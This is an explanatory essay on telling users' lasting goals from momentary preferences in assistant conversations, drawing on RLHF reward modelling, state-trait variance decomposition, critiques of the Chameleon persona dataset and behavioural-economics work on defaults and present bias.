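# Telling a user's lasting goals from momentary preferences in conversation

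## Goals, requests and what a reward model sees

Users of conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have both lasting goals and momentary preferences. A *lasting goal* is something a user wants across turns, and often across conversations, such as learning Italian, recovering from an injury or passing an exam. A *momentary preference* is what the user wants at one turn because of mood, circumstances or the preceding exchange. (A turn is one user message with its reply; a session is one whole conversation.) The two usually agree, so nobody needs to tell them apart. When they conflict, the assistant has to act on one or find a reply that serves both, and its developers need to know which one their training data reflects.

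Suppose a student starts a session by telling an assistant that they want to understand statistics for an exam. For eight turns, the student asks about averages and margins of error, and the assistant explains them. At turn nine, close to midnight, the student writes "just give me the answer".

The student may be impatient. They still want to understand statistics and will want explanations again tomorrow, but tonight they want to finish one last exercise and go to bed. Their goal may also have changed. Around turn six, they may have decided that a bare pass would do, and that they want finished answers from now on. Or the request may serve their original goal, because they have already worked the exercise on paper, got 2.4, and want a number to compare it with before reading more.

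In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) gave 112 pupils aged 14 and 15 in three German schools a chat tutor to prepare for a later mathematics assessment, with no set problem to solve. Of the pupils' requests, 54% sought an explanation or a method, 24% sought an answer outright and 22% asked the tutor to confirm something. As the chats went on, requests shifted from explanations towards answers and confirmation. The aims pupils had stated beforehand barely predicted what they asked for, since aims and requests overlapped by 32.9%, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. Few pupils had set out to get answers. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), an earlier write-up by the same researchers of what appears to be the same study, reports that 11.8% ticked "just give me the final solutions", though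 36.8% ticked finishing as fast as possible. Pupils could tick several aims, and on average they ticked more than four.

Abdelghani and colleagues cannot establish from their data why the drift happened. They don't attribute it to laziness, and they allow that some pupils' aims changed as they got to know the task and that asking for confirmation can be good study practice. Once they knew a pupil's earlier score, the overall mix of requests did not detectably improve their prediction of the later test score, but the direction of change within the chat did. Pupils whose requests moved towards understanding did better without the tutor. This is a correlation in 89 pupils, but it suggests that a single "just give me the answer" is weak evidence about the person who typed it.

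Pupils' own accounts also support two of the readings. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) studied Chinese pupils preparing for the Zhongkao, the entrance examination for senior high school. One pupil, who had set up a problem correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, looked at the final answer first and used it to find her error. Another said that when time was tight, "I do not have the mental space to study it deeply". In a twelve-day trial of the researchers' tutoring app, pupils who had just finished a problem saw 93 offers of similar practice and accepted four. In interviews, some of them still wanted the app to keep hard problems for weekend review, so they seem to have been impatient in the moment without giving up their goal. Only twelve pupils took part, so the trial shows that these cases occur but provides little evidence of how common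 they are.

### What the training data records

Developers teach assistants what people like largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard sequence:

1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on good replies written by people.
2. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer collects many such picks.
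3. The developer trains a *reward model* on the picks. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1.

Step 3 needs a rule connecting scores to picks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. For two replies *a* and *b* to the same prompt, with scores *r(a)* and *r(b)*:

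P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

At turn nine, reply *a* is the bare number and reply *b* is the number with the working. The rater, who may be the student or a paid stranger reading the transcript, picks *a*. This adds one record to the dataset, containing the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply. The record is the same whether the student was tired, had given up on statistics or was checking their own work, so in each case training raises the score of the bare number relative to that of the worked solution.

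The prompt can contain the whole conversation, including the student's remark about the exam, and a reward model may well learn that such remarks shift what raters pick. But the label is still a single pick, and it doesn't record whether the student would make it again in the morning. Earlier sessions are usually missing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) writes the conventional reward model as a function of the query and the reply alone, so it has to add the user's stored memories as a third input. Many RLHF methods also treat prompts as independent, as Liu and colleagues note, so the same student's session the next day enters the data as if it were unrelated to this one.

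Collecting more choices doesn't solve this problem if the records don't show who made each choice and on what occasion. Suppose a student in this position picks the bare answer on seven nights out of ten. The best-fitting reward model then scores the bare answer about 0.85 points higher. A student who mildly prefers bare answers every night would produce that figure, but so would one who badly wants them on seven nights and badly wants explanations on the other three. Pooling many raters' choices hides differences between people in the same way. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same formula to the same three-part records.

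### Duration and endorsement

*How long* a preference lasts is one question. Whether the user *endorses* it, meaning that they would stand by it on reflection, is another. All four combinations turn up in ordinary life:

| | The user stands by it | The user does not stand by it |
|---|---|---|
| **It lasts** | A woman learning Italian wants every mistake corrected, this month and next. | A man has read the news in bed every night for years and wishes he could stop. |
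| **It passes** | A traveller with four minutes to catch a train wants the platform number and nothing else. | After a row with his manager, an employee asks for help with an insulting resignation letter. By morning he is glad he never sent it. |

An assistant that always treated the long-term preference as the real one would serve the news habit and lecture the traveller. The student's impatience could belong in either cell of the bottom row, because the message at turn nine is the same whether they think the next morning that going to bed was sensible or wish they had worked the exercise through.

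Writers on the subject often treat the two questions as one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Their identity layer includes commitments that persist over time, which is a matter of duration, and higher-order preferences about which of one's own motives should govern one's actions, which is a matter of endorsement. The two often go together, which is presumably why the layer seems natural, but the man with the news habit has a persistent preference and a higher-order preference against it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats feedback uniformly, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. Depth in that sense is closer to endorsement than to duration, so even a reward model with exact information about how long each preference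 lasted would be open to the objection.

Engineers have mostly worked on how long preferences last, often within a single conversation. Research on task-oriented dialogue systems, such as those that book flights and restaurants, has terms for this distinction. In *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) call what the user wants from the whole dialogue the "user goal" and what the user wants at one turn the "user intent". In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had raters judge single turns and whole conversations separately, and they describe conversation-level preferences as more stable and turn-level ones as short-term and dependent on context. Neither scheme accounts for regret. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec offer guidance on the separate question of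 what an assistant should do when a request conflicts with a deeper goal.

### Four parts of an observed preference

The question of duration, at least, has a simple formal statement. Take some measure of how strongly a user prefers one type of reply to another, and write each observation of it as a sum:

observed preference = user part + session part + turn part + noise

The *user part* is the person's average leaning across all their sessions. The *session part* is how far a whole conversation departs from that average, for example because the user is tired or has a deadline. The *turn part* is how far one turn departs from the rest of its session, for example because the last explanation ran too long or the user has a result to check. *Noise* is whatever would change if the same person judged the same replies again under the same conditions, such as a misread line or an arbitrary choice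 between two replies they like equally.

In this example, positive numbers mean that the student prefers a worked explanation, and the values are made up. A user part of +2, a session part of −1 for the late hour, a turn part of −1.5 and noise of +0.1 add up to −0.4, so the student picks the bare answer. The dataset records the choice but not these values. If the student is impatient, the negative values are in the session and turn parts. If they are checking their work, nearly all of the negative amount is in the turn part, and it disappears once they have compared the two results. A changed goal lowers the user part, but the formula holds that part constant, so on the first night the change can't be distinguished from an unusual session.

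The user part is a lasting preference for a type of reply, not the lasting goal itself. A student who learns best by checking answers could have a strong, steady preference for bare answers and an equally steady wish to understand. The sum also doesn't show whether users endorse their preferences, since the user part would include a regretted habit along with everything else that lasts.

Psychologists fit sums of this form to data from phone surveys that ask people how they feel several times a day. *What's in a Day?* (de Haan-Rietdijk, Kuppens and Hamaker, 2016) splits such ratings into a person's usual level, the day's departure from it and the moment's departure from the day. In one sample of 95 Belgian students who rated their negative emotions for a week, the three parts accounted for roughly 46%, 15% and 39% of the variance. Preferences over replies may not divide the same way as moods,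 but the arithmetic of averaging still applies. Ten ratings from a single day all share that day's departure, so averaging them doesn't remove it. With the Belgian figures, and ignoring any carry-over between ratings, the average of ten ratings from one day has about three and a half times the error variance of the average of ten ratings from ten different days, as an estimate of the person's usual level. One long session therefore gives a developer much better evidence of what a user wanted at the time than of what that user usually wants.

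Session and turn effects are also easy to mistake for each other. When de Haan-Rietdijk and colleagues simulated people whose days differed but whose moments did not influence one another, a model that left out the day level estimated substantial carry-over from one moment to the next, with a coefficient of 0.21 when the true value was zero. Real carry-over can also be mistaken for differences between days. If a student asks for short answers at turns seven, eight and nine, the student may have been tired all evening, or each short answer may have made it more natural to ask for another.

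Their model has no separate noise term, so noise ends up in the moment-level part. Separating it takes more than one measurement of the same moment. *Measuring motivational relationship processes in experience sampling* gives formulas that separate error from differences between people, days and moments, using several questionnaire items per occasion. For preferences over replies, the nearest equivalent is to ask the same person to judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side 68% of the time, and 74% where they had first called one reply "much better". If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the two would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so noise alone could explain the result. A real change in what people wanted could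 also explain it, because the second judgement came from a different session three days later.

Some inconsistency in ratings is hard to explain as anything but noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that standard RLHF assumes a stable preference behind every rating, when many ratings have none. This is hard to check in the most widely used datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same reply twice.

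## How much of what users express is stable

When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, their answers agreed 68% of the time. Each person judged each pair only once per occasion, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise and how much was real change. Psychologists separate the two with a method from *latent state-trait theory*, which Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) revised. The theory starts from the facts that every measurement contains error and takes place in some situation.

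The theory defines its terms as averages. In the definitions that *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* gives, a person's *latent state* is the average score they would get if someone could measure them again and again in one situation. Their *latent trait* is their average across situations. The gap between the two is the *state residual*, and whatever separates an actual score from the latent state is measurement error:

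score = trait + state residual + error

If each session with an assistant counts as one situation, the trait is the user part of the sum in the previous section, and the state residual is the session part. The error includes both the turn part and the noise.

To estimate these parts, researchers need at least two measurements on each of at least two occasions. In *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children*, children twice did a task in which they sometimes had to hold back a response. The researchers split the trials that required holding back into two halves for each occasion. Halves from different days share only the trait, so their covariance (how far they vary together) estimates the trait variance. Halves from the same day also share that day's influences, such as mood, so subtracting the trait variance from their covariance leaves the state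 variance.

The equivalent for an assistant would be to have each user compare a bare answer with a worked explanation twice in each of two sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the preference scores have a total variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.67 within sessions and 0.27 across sessions. The user then accounts for 0.27 of the variance, which the theory calls *consistency*. The session accounts for 0.40, called *occasion specificity*, and single turns and noise account for the remaining 0.33. Some researchers leave error out of the denominator, as *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* does, and the same data then give a consistency of 0.27 / 0.67, or 0.40.

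### The Chameleon dataset

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is a simpler statistic that needs only one score per occasion:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 1 means that each person always gets the same score, and an ICC of 0 means that people have no lasting differences. The variance within people includes both state and error, which the ICC can't separate.

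*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applies the ICC to Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, with three posts per user, each from a different community. Two programs extracted psychological cues from every post. SEANCE matches words against lists of emotional and social vocabulary, while LangExtract uses the language model GPT-4o to find revealing phrases. GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author, once using each program's cues. This gave scores on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC was 0.26 with SEANCE and 0.28 with LangExtract, so 72–74% of the variance was within persons. Harry and colleagues conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do.

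This conclusion counts all the variance within a person as state, but the formula estimates state and error jointly. The 74% could be mostly mood or mostly scoring mistakes. There is reason to suspect mistakes, because the two programs' scores for the same posts barely correlated, at 0.06 on average and 0.12 at best on a single scale. If both programs measured the same thing equally well and made independent errors, that correlation would equal the share of variance that isn't error, or about 6%. The true share could be even lower, since GPT-4o filled in both sets of questionnaires and any quirks in its answers would raise the correlation.

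Harry and colleagues reply that whole profiles agree much better than single scales. Across the 26 scores for one post, the two programs correlate at 0.71 on average. But their formula appears to use raw scores. Most people score fairly high on benevolence and low on gambling, so even the profiles of two unrelated posts would look alike. Comparing one program's profile of a post with the other program's profile of a different post would show how much of the 0.71 comes from this similarity.

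With three posts per person, noise wouldn't make the ICCs vary more across scales and between programs, contrary to another of Harry and colleagues' arguments. The average of three random numbers has a third of the variance of one of them, so an ICC that isn't corrected for this comes out at about (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25 on every scale, even if people have no lasting differences. The reported ICCs run from 0.25 to 0.31. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that three posts per user inflate the between-person share, and they infer that the true within-person share may be higher than 74%. That may be right, but the uncorrected ICC would be near 0.25 whether the variation within people was all mood or all noise.

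Their sorting of posts into six psychological types has the same weakness. Posts from 94.7% of users fell into at least two types, and posts from 50.7% fell into three. Sorting posts at random into six equal groups would give 97.2% and 55.6%, and unequal groups would give lower figures.

The best evidence for real states is that scores shifted as expected in particular communities. With both programs, posts in r/SuicideWatch scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in r/AskReddit, a general forum. Posts in r/personalfinance scored higher on security and achievement. So some of the within-person variance is real, although it may reflect a community's topic as well as its users' moods. These comparisons can't show how large the real part is, because the three communities tested against r/AskReddit supplied only 221 of the 5,001 posts.

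Two of the same researchers later corrected the ICC for the small number of posts in *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026). The average over the five main personality scales falls to 0.013, so only about 1% of the variance lies between people. Harry and Feng take this as evidence that behaviour varies almost entirely from one situation to the next. It seems more likely that the scores barely measure personality. Harry and colleagues report that earlier studies tracking people's behaviour over time typically found ICCs of 0.20 to 0.40, and a method that finds almost no lasting differences in extraversion among 1,667 people has probably missed them. Measurement is a general weakness in this field. Bader, Columbus and colleagues observe in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* that researchers usually assess momentary personality with ad hoc measures.

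Harry and Feng also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, play the same users from fixed written profiles. Differences between the simulated people accounted for 91% of the variance in its ratings, or 80% when the prompt named the community. The contrast with 1% in the real scores is partly artificial, because those scores contain extraction errors that the simulated ratings don't. Even so, 80% to 91% is far above what studies of real people find, so developers who test an assistant on simulated users of this kind are likely to underestimate how much one person varies.

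### Reward models and user profiles

Harry and colleagues also used Chameleon to test reward models. They collected 127 questions, some from opinion surveys and some about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. GPT-4o answered each question once, with no information about the user. Each of three reward models then scored every answer seven times, once with no profile in the prompt and once with each of six user profiles. The table gives the change in score relative to no profile, in standard deviations.

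| Reward model | Distressed-Vulnerable | Driven-Assertive | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

When the user was anxious and unsure of themselves, the same answer scored higher with one reward model and lower with the other two. Harry and colleagues warn that training an assistant with ArmoRM would teach it to prioritise vulnerable users, while training it with Skywork would teach it to deprioritise them.

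The table doesn't support such a specific warning. Each reward model moved in the same direction for all six profiles, and Skywork penalised the confident user almost as much as the distressed one. The models may have been reacting mostly to the presence of a long psychological description in the prompt. The description also listed personality scores, values and attitudes to risk without indicating that any were temporary, so the test can't separate responses to the user's state from responses to their traits.

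A shift like this needn't affect training either, because an equal change to both replies' scores cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. Harry and colleagues scored one reply per question, so they couldn't observe whether a profile changed which reply scored higher. A more direct test would use the reward model to score a reassuring reply and a brisk one, and check whether the higher-scoring reply changed when the user went from panicking to confident.

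They also call language models "state-blind" because the models' answers differed little from one profile to another. But the prompt told the model to answer *as* the person in the profile, so the result is about role-play. An assistant might still treat an anxious user differently from a confident one.

### Ratings and habits that look stable

Studies of how people respond to AI messages have found much more stability. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five situations from the past week. For each situation, they rated up to eight AI-written messages encouraging them to exercise. The researchers measured 17 outcomes, including how personal, effective and annoying a message seemed. The ICC was between 0.54 and 0.82 for 16 of them, and 0.23 for perceived empathy.

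All these ratings came from a single session. If a participant was irritable that day, the irritation could affect every rating and would then appear in the analysis as a difference between people. With the illustrative variances above, a one-session study would yield an ICC of 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67, although only the 0.27 would reflect differences that last beyond that day. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that their person-level results describe one point in time, but they still call the differences stable.

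Ratings also reflect how generous a person is. Someone who gives every message a six raises the ICC, but their ratings don't show which message they prefer. Reward models learn from choices between replies, where generosity cancels out because it raises both replies' scores equally. An ICC computed on ratings therefore doesn't measure how stable a person's preference for one kind of reply over another is. That preference could be much less stable than their ratings, or more stable.

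Users' habits may also be stable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed the conversations of 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, comparing the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. The complexity of users' messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and the share of conversations in which the user's task was completed rose by 0–2%. Changes in the whole population of users were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

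These results don't rule out large day-to-day swings, because averaging over a quarter of someone's active days removes most of them. A student who wants explanations in the afternoon and only answers at midnight would look steady as long as the proportion of each stayed the same. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that their averages across users could hide individuals who changed in opposite directions.

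Geiser, Keller and colleagues, in *Distinguishing state variability from trait change in longitudinal data*, separate reversible variation around a person's usual level from a lasting change in that level. Chameleon was an attempt to measure the variation, while the Copilot study looked for lasting change. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a person can vary a great deal around a level that hardly changes. Neither measured which replies users prefer, and a user could give up a goal such as learning statistics while their sentence length stayed the same for six months.

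### Twenty turns in one session or five

A developer who wants to know a user's lasting preference can average what the user preferred at many turns. As with the Belgian students' mood ratings, how well the average works depends on how those turns are spread over sessions. For *n* turns divided evenly among *s* sessions:

reliability = user variance / (user variance + session variance / *s* + turn variance / *n*)

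Reliability here means the share of the differences between users' averages that comes from lasting differences between the users. With variances of 0.27 for the user, 0.40 for the session and 0.33 for the turn (including noise), the formula gives:

| Turns | Sessions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.74 |
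| 20 | 20 | 0.88 |

Averaging more turns from one conversation doesn't remove the effect of the user's mood in that session, so reliability can't exceed 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.40), or about 0.40, however long the session runs. Two turns from different sessions give slightly higher reliability.

The result depends heavily on how much of the variation within a person comes from differences between sessions. If the session variance were only 0.05 and the turn variance 0.68, with the user variance still at 0.27, twenty turns from one session would have a reliability of 0.76, and spreading them over five sessions would raise it only to 0.86. The ICC would be 0.27 in both cases. It therefore matters whether Chameleon's 74% is mood or error, because a developer can average out errors within one long conversation but needs other conversations to average out a mood.

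The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, as does the model in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, where the state residuals are uncorrelated. Real sessions often aren't independent. If a student talks to an assistant on five evenings in the week before an exam, the same deadline affects all five sessions, and averaging them doesn't remove its effect from the estimate.

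## Stated and revealed preferences in behavioural economics

A developer with hundreds of independent sessions from every user could average out noise and mood and learn what each user usually chooses, but would still not know whether those choices serve the user. A man who regrets his news habit would have some of the most consistent choices in the dataset. Economists have the same problem when they study what people buy and how much they save.

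Economists start from *revealed preference*, which is what a person's choices imply they want. If a shopper can afford either pears or apples and buys pears, the economist infers that the shopper prefers pears. From enough choices, the economist can build a scale of value that accounts for all of them, much as a reward model is fitted to raters' picks. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. Normative preferences often match the preferences a person endorses, but people can endorse a choice that harms them.

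Beshears and colleagues accept that some choices show what a person prefers. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has presumably tasted both, and she finds out at once whether she chose well. But a worker who puts all their retirement savings into their employer's shares may have misjudged the risk rather than wanted it, since workers in surveys rate their employer's shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

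### Where choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues argue that five conditions make a gap between people's choices and their interests more likely. The middle column gives their evidence, and the last column lists what an assistant's developer could look for.

| Condition | Evidence | Counterpart in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | People stay with a default because they put off changing it or take it for advice. | The user never asked for this kind of reply and has only put up with it. |
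| Complexity | For every ten extra funds on a retirement plan's menu, participation falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. | The user or rater picks between long, technical replies. |
| Limited experience | New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones. | The user is new to the subject, or to assistants. |
| Third-party marketing | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ tenfold, partly because of branding. | The user picks an option that the assistant or an advertiser has just promoted. |
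| Choice over time | People plan to do something worthwhile later and then don't do it. | The reply pays off tonight and costs the user something next week. |

These conditions affect some kinds of training data more than others. A rater who compares two replies has to pick one, so passive choice plays little part in a standard RLHF dataset. It matters far more in logs of ordinary use, where a developer might assume that a student who skims an explanation and carries on approves of it. Complexity is a bigger problem in raters' comparisons, because a rater who can't follow either of two derivations still has to choose, and people tend to avoid the more complicated option.

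### Four enrolment designs

The best-known evidence on passive choice comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension into which employees pay part of their wages. Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives participation rates at a typical firm after one year of employment, under four ways of joining:

| How employees join | Participation |
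|---|---|
| Employees have to sign up | 40% |
| Employees tick a box on a much simpler form | 50% |
| Employees have to answer yes or no | 70% |
| The employer enrols everyone who doesn't opt out | 90% |

All four figures are revealed preferences, and Laibson asks which of them is the normative one. Suppose that anyone who would join under one design would also join under every design below it in the table. Then 40 employees in 100 join under every design, ten join under none, and the other 50 join or not depending on the design. For those 50, enrolment is very weak evidence of how much they want a pension.

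These are round figures for teaching, but the studies behind them found effects of similar size. In a later review, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report that automatic enrolment raised participation from 37% to 86% at one large company. At two others, a tick-box form raised participation by 10 to 20 percentage points among employees who had not joined. The default also affects how much people save. When one employer's default contribution was 3% of pay, 28% of employees contributed 3% and 24% contributed 6%. Under a 6% default, 4% contributed 3% and 49% contributed 6%.

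An assistant can produce the same effect. Whether it gives full explanations or bare answers by default, most students will probably accept what they get. In either case, the developer could take the logs as evidence that the designers had guessed students' preferences correctly.

Some of the effect fades with time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compares employees hired just before and just after nine firms introduced automatic saving policies. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, extrapolating from the first year would have suggested 2.2%. Over time, employees who had to enrol themselves caught up, which accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the difference. Another 0.9 points come from people withdrawing the money when they left the firm. These withdrawals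 could be impulsive, but Beshears and colleagues note that someone between jobs may badly need the cash.

### Choosing for now and for later

Economists usually describe the fifth condition, choice over time, with the *beta-delta* formula, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If *u₀* is the benefit a person gets now, *u₁* the benefit one period later and so on, the person values the whole sequence at:

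U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting, which shrinks a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. Beta (β) is a single extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. When β is below 1, the person has *present bias*.

Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a person can have a reward of 6 at one date or 10 a period later. While both dates are in the future, β halves both rewards to 3 and 5, so the person plans to wait for the 10. When the first date arrives, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so the person takes the 6. The rewards have not changed, but an economist who observed both decisions would have two contradictory revealed preferences for the same person.

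People discount future effort as well as future rewards. Suppose a student gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate, and working through an explanation takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day. When the student plans the work in advance, both are halved and it is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the student intends to do it. When it is time to start, only the benefit is halved and the work is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so the student asks for the answer.

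A β of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic but is probably too low for most people. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. They found that present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. With δ = 1, a person switches to the sooner reward only if it is worth more than β times the later one. At β = 0.75, the 10 is worth 7.5 at the moment of choice, so a person with the average β would refuse the 6 but accept an 8. Present bias should therefore overturn plans mainly when the two options are fairly close in value.

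*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read et al., 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which people made real choices from 24 films, picking either several at once or each one separately. Some films were "lowbrow", such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and others "highbrow", such as *Schindler's List*. According to Laibson's *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), 66% picked a lowbrow film for that night, 37% picked one for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after. Present bias explains only part of this pattern. Read et al. also predicted, and found, that people mix their choices more when they choose several films at once, so someone who had taken a comedy for tonight might add a serious film for next week simply for variety.

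Variety can't explain the results when people choose one thing at a time. In another experiment that Laibson describes, 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate when they were going to eat it that day. In a third, very thirsty people were offered juice now or twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the smaller amount. When the experimenters moved both options back by twenty minutes, only 30% did. Delays of minutes changed what people chose, so present bias could plausibly operate within a single session with an assistant.

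The effect seems to be smaller outside the laboratory. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) followed 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Volunteers had rated how much short-term enjoyment and how much long-term value each film offered. Customers kept the more worthy films longer. When the first of two films rented in a row was the worthier, the chance that the customer returned it second rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%. Customers also held on to worthy films less as they gained experience, which is evidence against the idea that delaying them had been the best policy.

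Money experiments are harder to interpret. A person may take cash today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay next month, and they don't have to spend it that day. Even so, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found present bias for both money and food among 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. According to the working-paper version, students took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance.

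Present bias may depend on how certain an outcome is, as well as how soon it comes. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, with the choice made either two days ahead or just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain. A student who types "just give me the answer" can be almost sure of getting one within seconds, so typical laboratory estimates may understate how tempting that request is.

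Some people anticipate the problem and restrict their own future choices. In a proofreading experiment described in Laibson's lecture, participants could set themselves deadlines that cost a dollar for each day they were late, and 37 of 51 did. People in that group earned $13, compared with $5 for those who had only a final deadline and $20 for those who were assigned evenly spaced deadlines. In another study, workers could choose a contract that would halve their piece rate if they missed a target and never pay more than the ordinary contract. They chose it 39% of the time, and were 11 percentage points more likely to do so the evening before work. If a student opens a session with "don't give me the answer, even if I beg", the assistant has similar evidence that the student cares enough about a goal to give something up for it. This doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow that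 request or a later one for the answer, since people disagree about whether someone's earlier plan has any authority over what they want when they have to do the work.

### Six ways to infer interests

Beshears and colleagues propose six methods for estimating normative preferences when choices alone are unreliable. They consider each method imperfect and recommend using all six together.

*Structural estimation* means writing down a model of behaviour that includes mistakes, fitting it to data, and then deciding which parts of the model to treat as people's real preferences. Laibson and two co-authors did this with American households, many of which had large retirement savings while borrowing on credit cards at about 14% interest. They estimated β at 0.70 and δ at 0.96. An economist can then treat δ as the household's real patience and β as an error. To do the same, an assistant's developer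 would need requests that the same user made both in advance and at the time, such as a choice on Monday about Thursday's session and another on Thursday itself. The developer could measure how far the two choices differ, but would still have to decide whether to treat β as an error. Models that separate the impulsive and reflective selves of platform users, covered in a later section, rest on a similar decision.

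An easier method is to remove the default and require an *active decision*. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, found that requiring a firm's new employees to say yes or no to its pension plan raised enrolment by 28 percentage points over ordinary sign-up. After three months, their saving matched the pattern that ordinary sign-up took thirty months to produce. An assistant could ask at the start of a session whether the student wants explanations or answers. In Laibson's model, compulsory choice works best when people are well informed, present-biased and different from one another; otherwise a good default does better. The question has to come at the right time, because a required choice stops people from drifting but doesn't remove present bias, and a student asked at turn nine would probably still choose the answer.

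*Asymptotic choice* gives more weight to what people do once they have had time to learn. Each time a credit card holder pays a fee, such as a late fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third, so the early fees look like mistakes rather than a willingness to pay. The equivalent for an assistant is the style of reply that users settle on after months of use. Giving more weight to these later choices helps with errors that users notice and correct, but not with habits they keep and regret. It can also mislead if users who dislike the assistant leave before the developer observes their later choices.

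Developers already use *aggregated* preferences when they pool ratings from many people. If individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the average choice is a good guide to what people typically need. But the average keeps any error that most people share. For example, pooling a million requests from tired students would give a very precise estimate of what tired students ask for, which may differ from what they need.

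*Informed preferences* are the choices of experts, or of ordinary people with proper training. For statistics homework, these could be ratings by teachers or by students who have already sat the exam. A short briefing probably isn't enough to make a rater informed. Employees over 59½ who didn't claim their employer's full matching contribution were turning down free money, but a two-page survey explaining this did not lead non-participants to enrol. Beshears and colleagues conclude that decision-making skills are costly to teach. A rating guideline that reminds raters to consider the user's long-term goal may change their picks just as little.

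The remaining method is to ask people what they want.

### What people say they want

Economists have traditionally distrusted stated preferences as *cheap talk*, since people can claim a noble aim without acting on it. Pension research gives some support for this distrust. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Smokers show a similar gap. In figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but started again.

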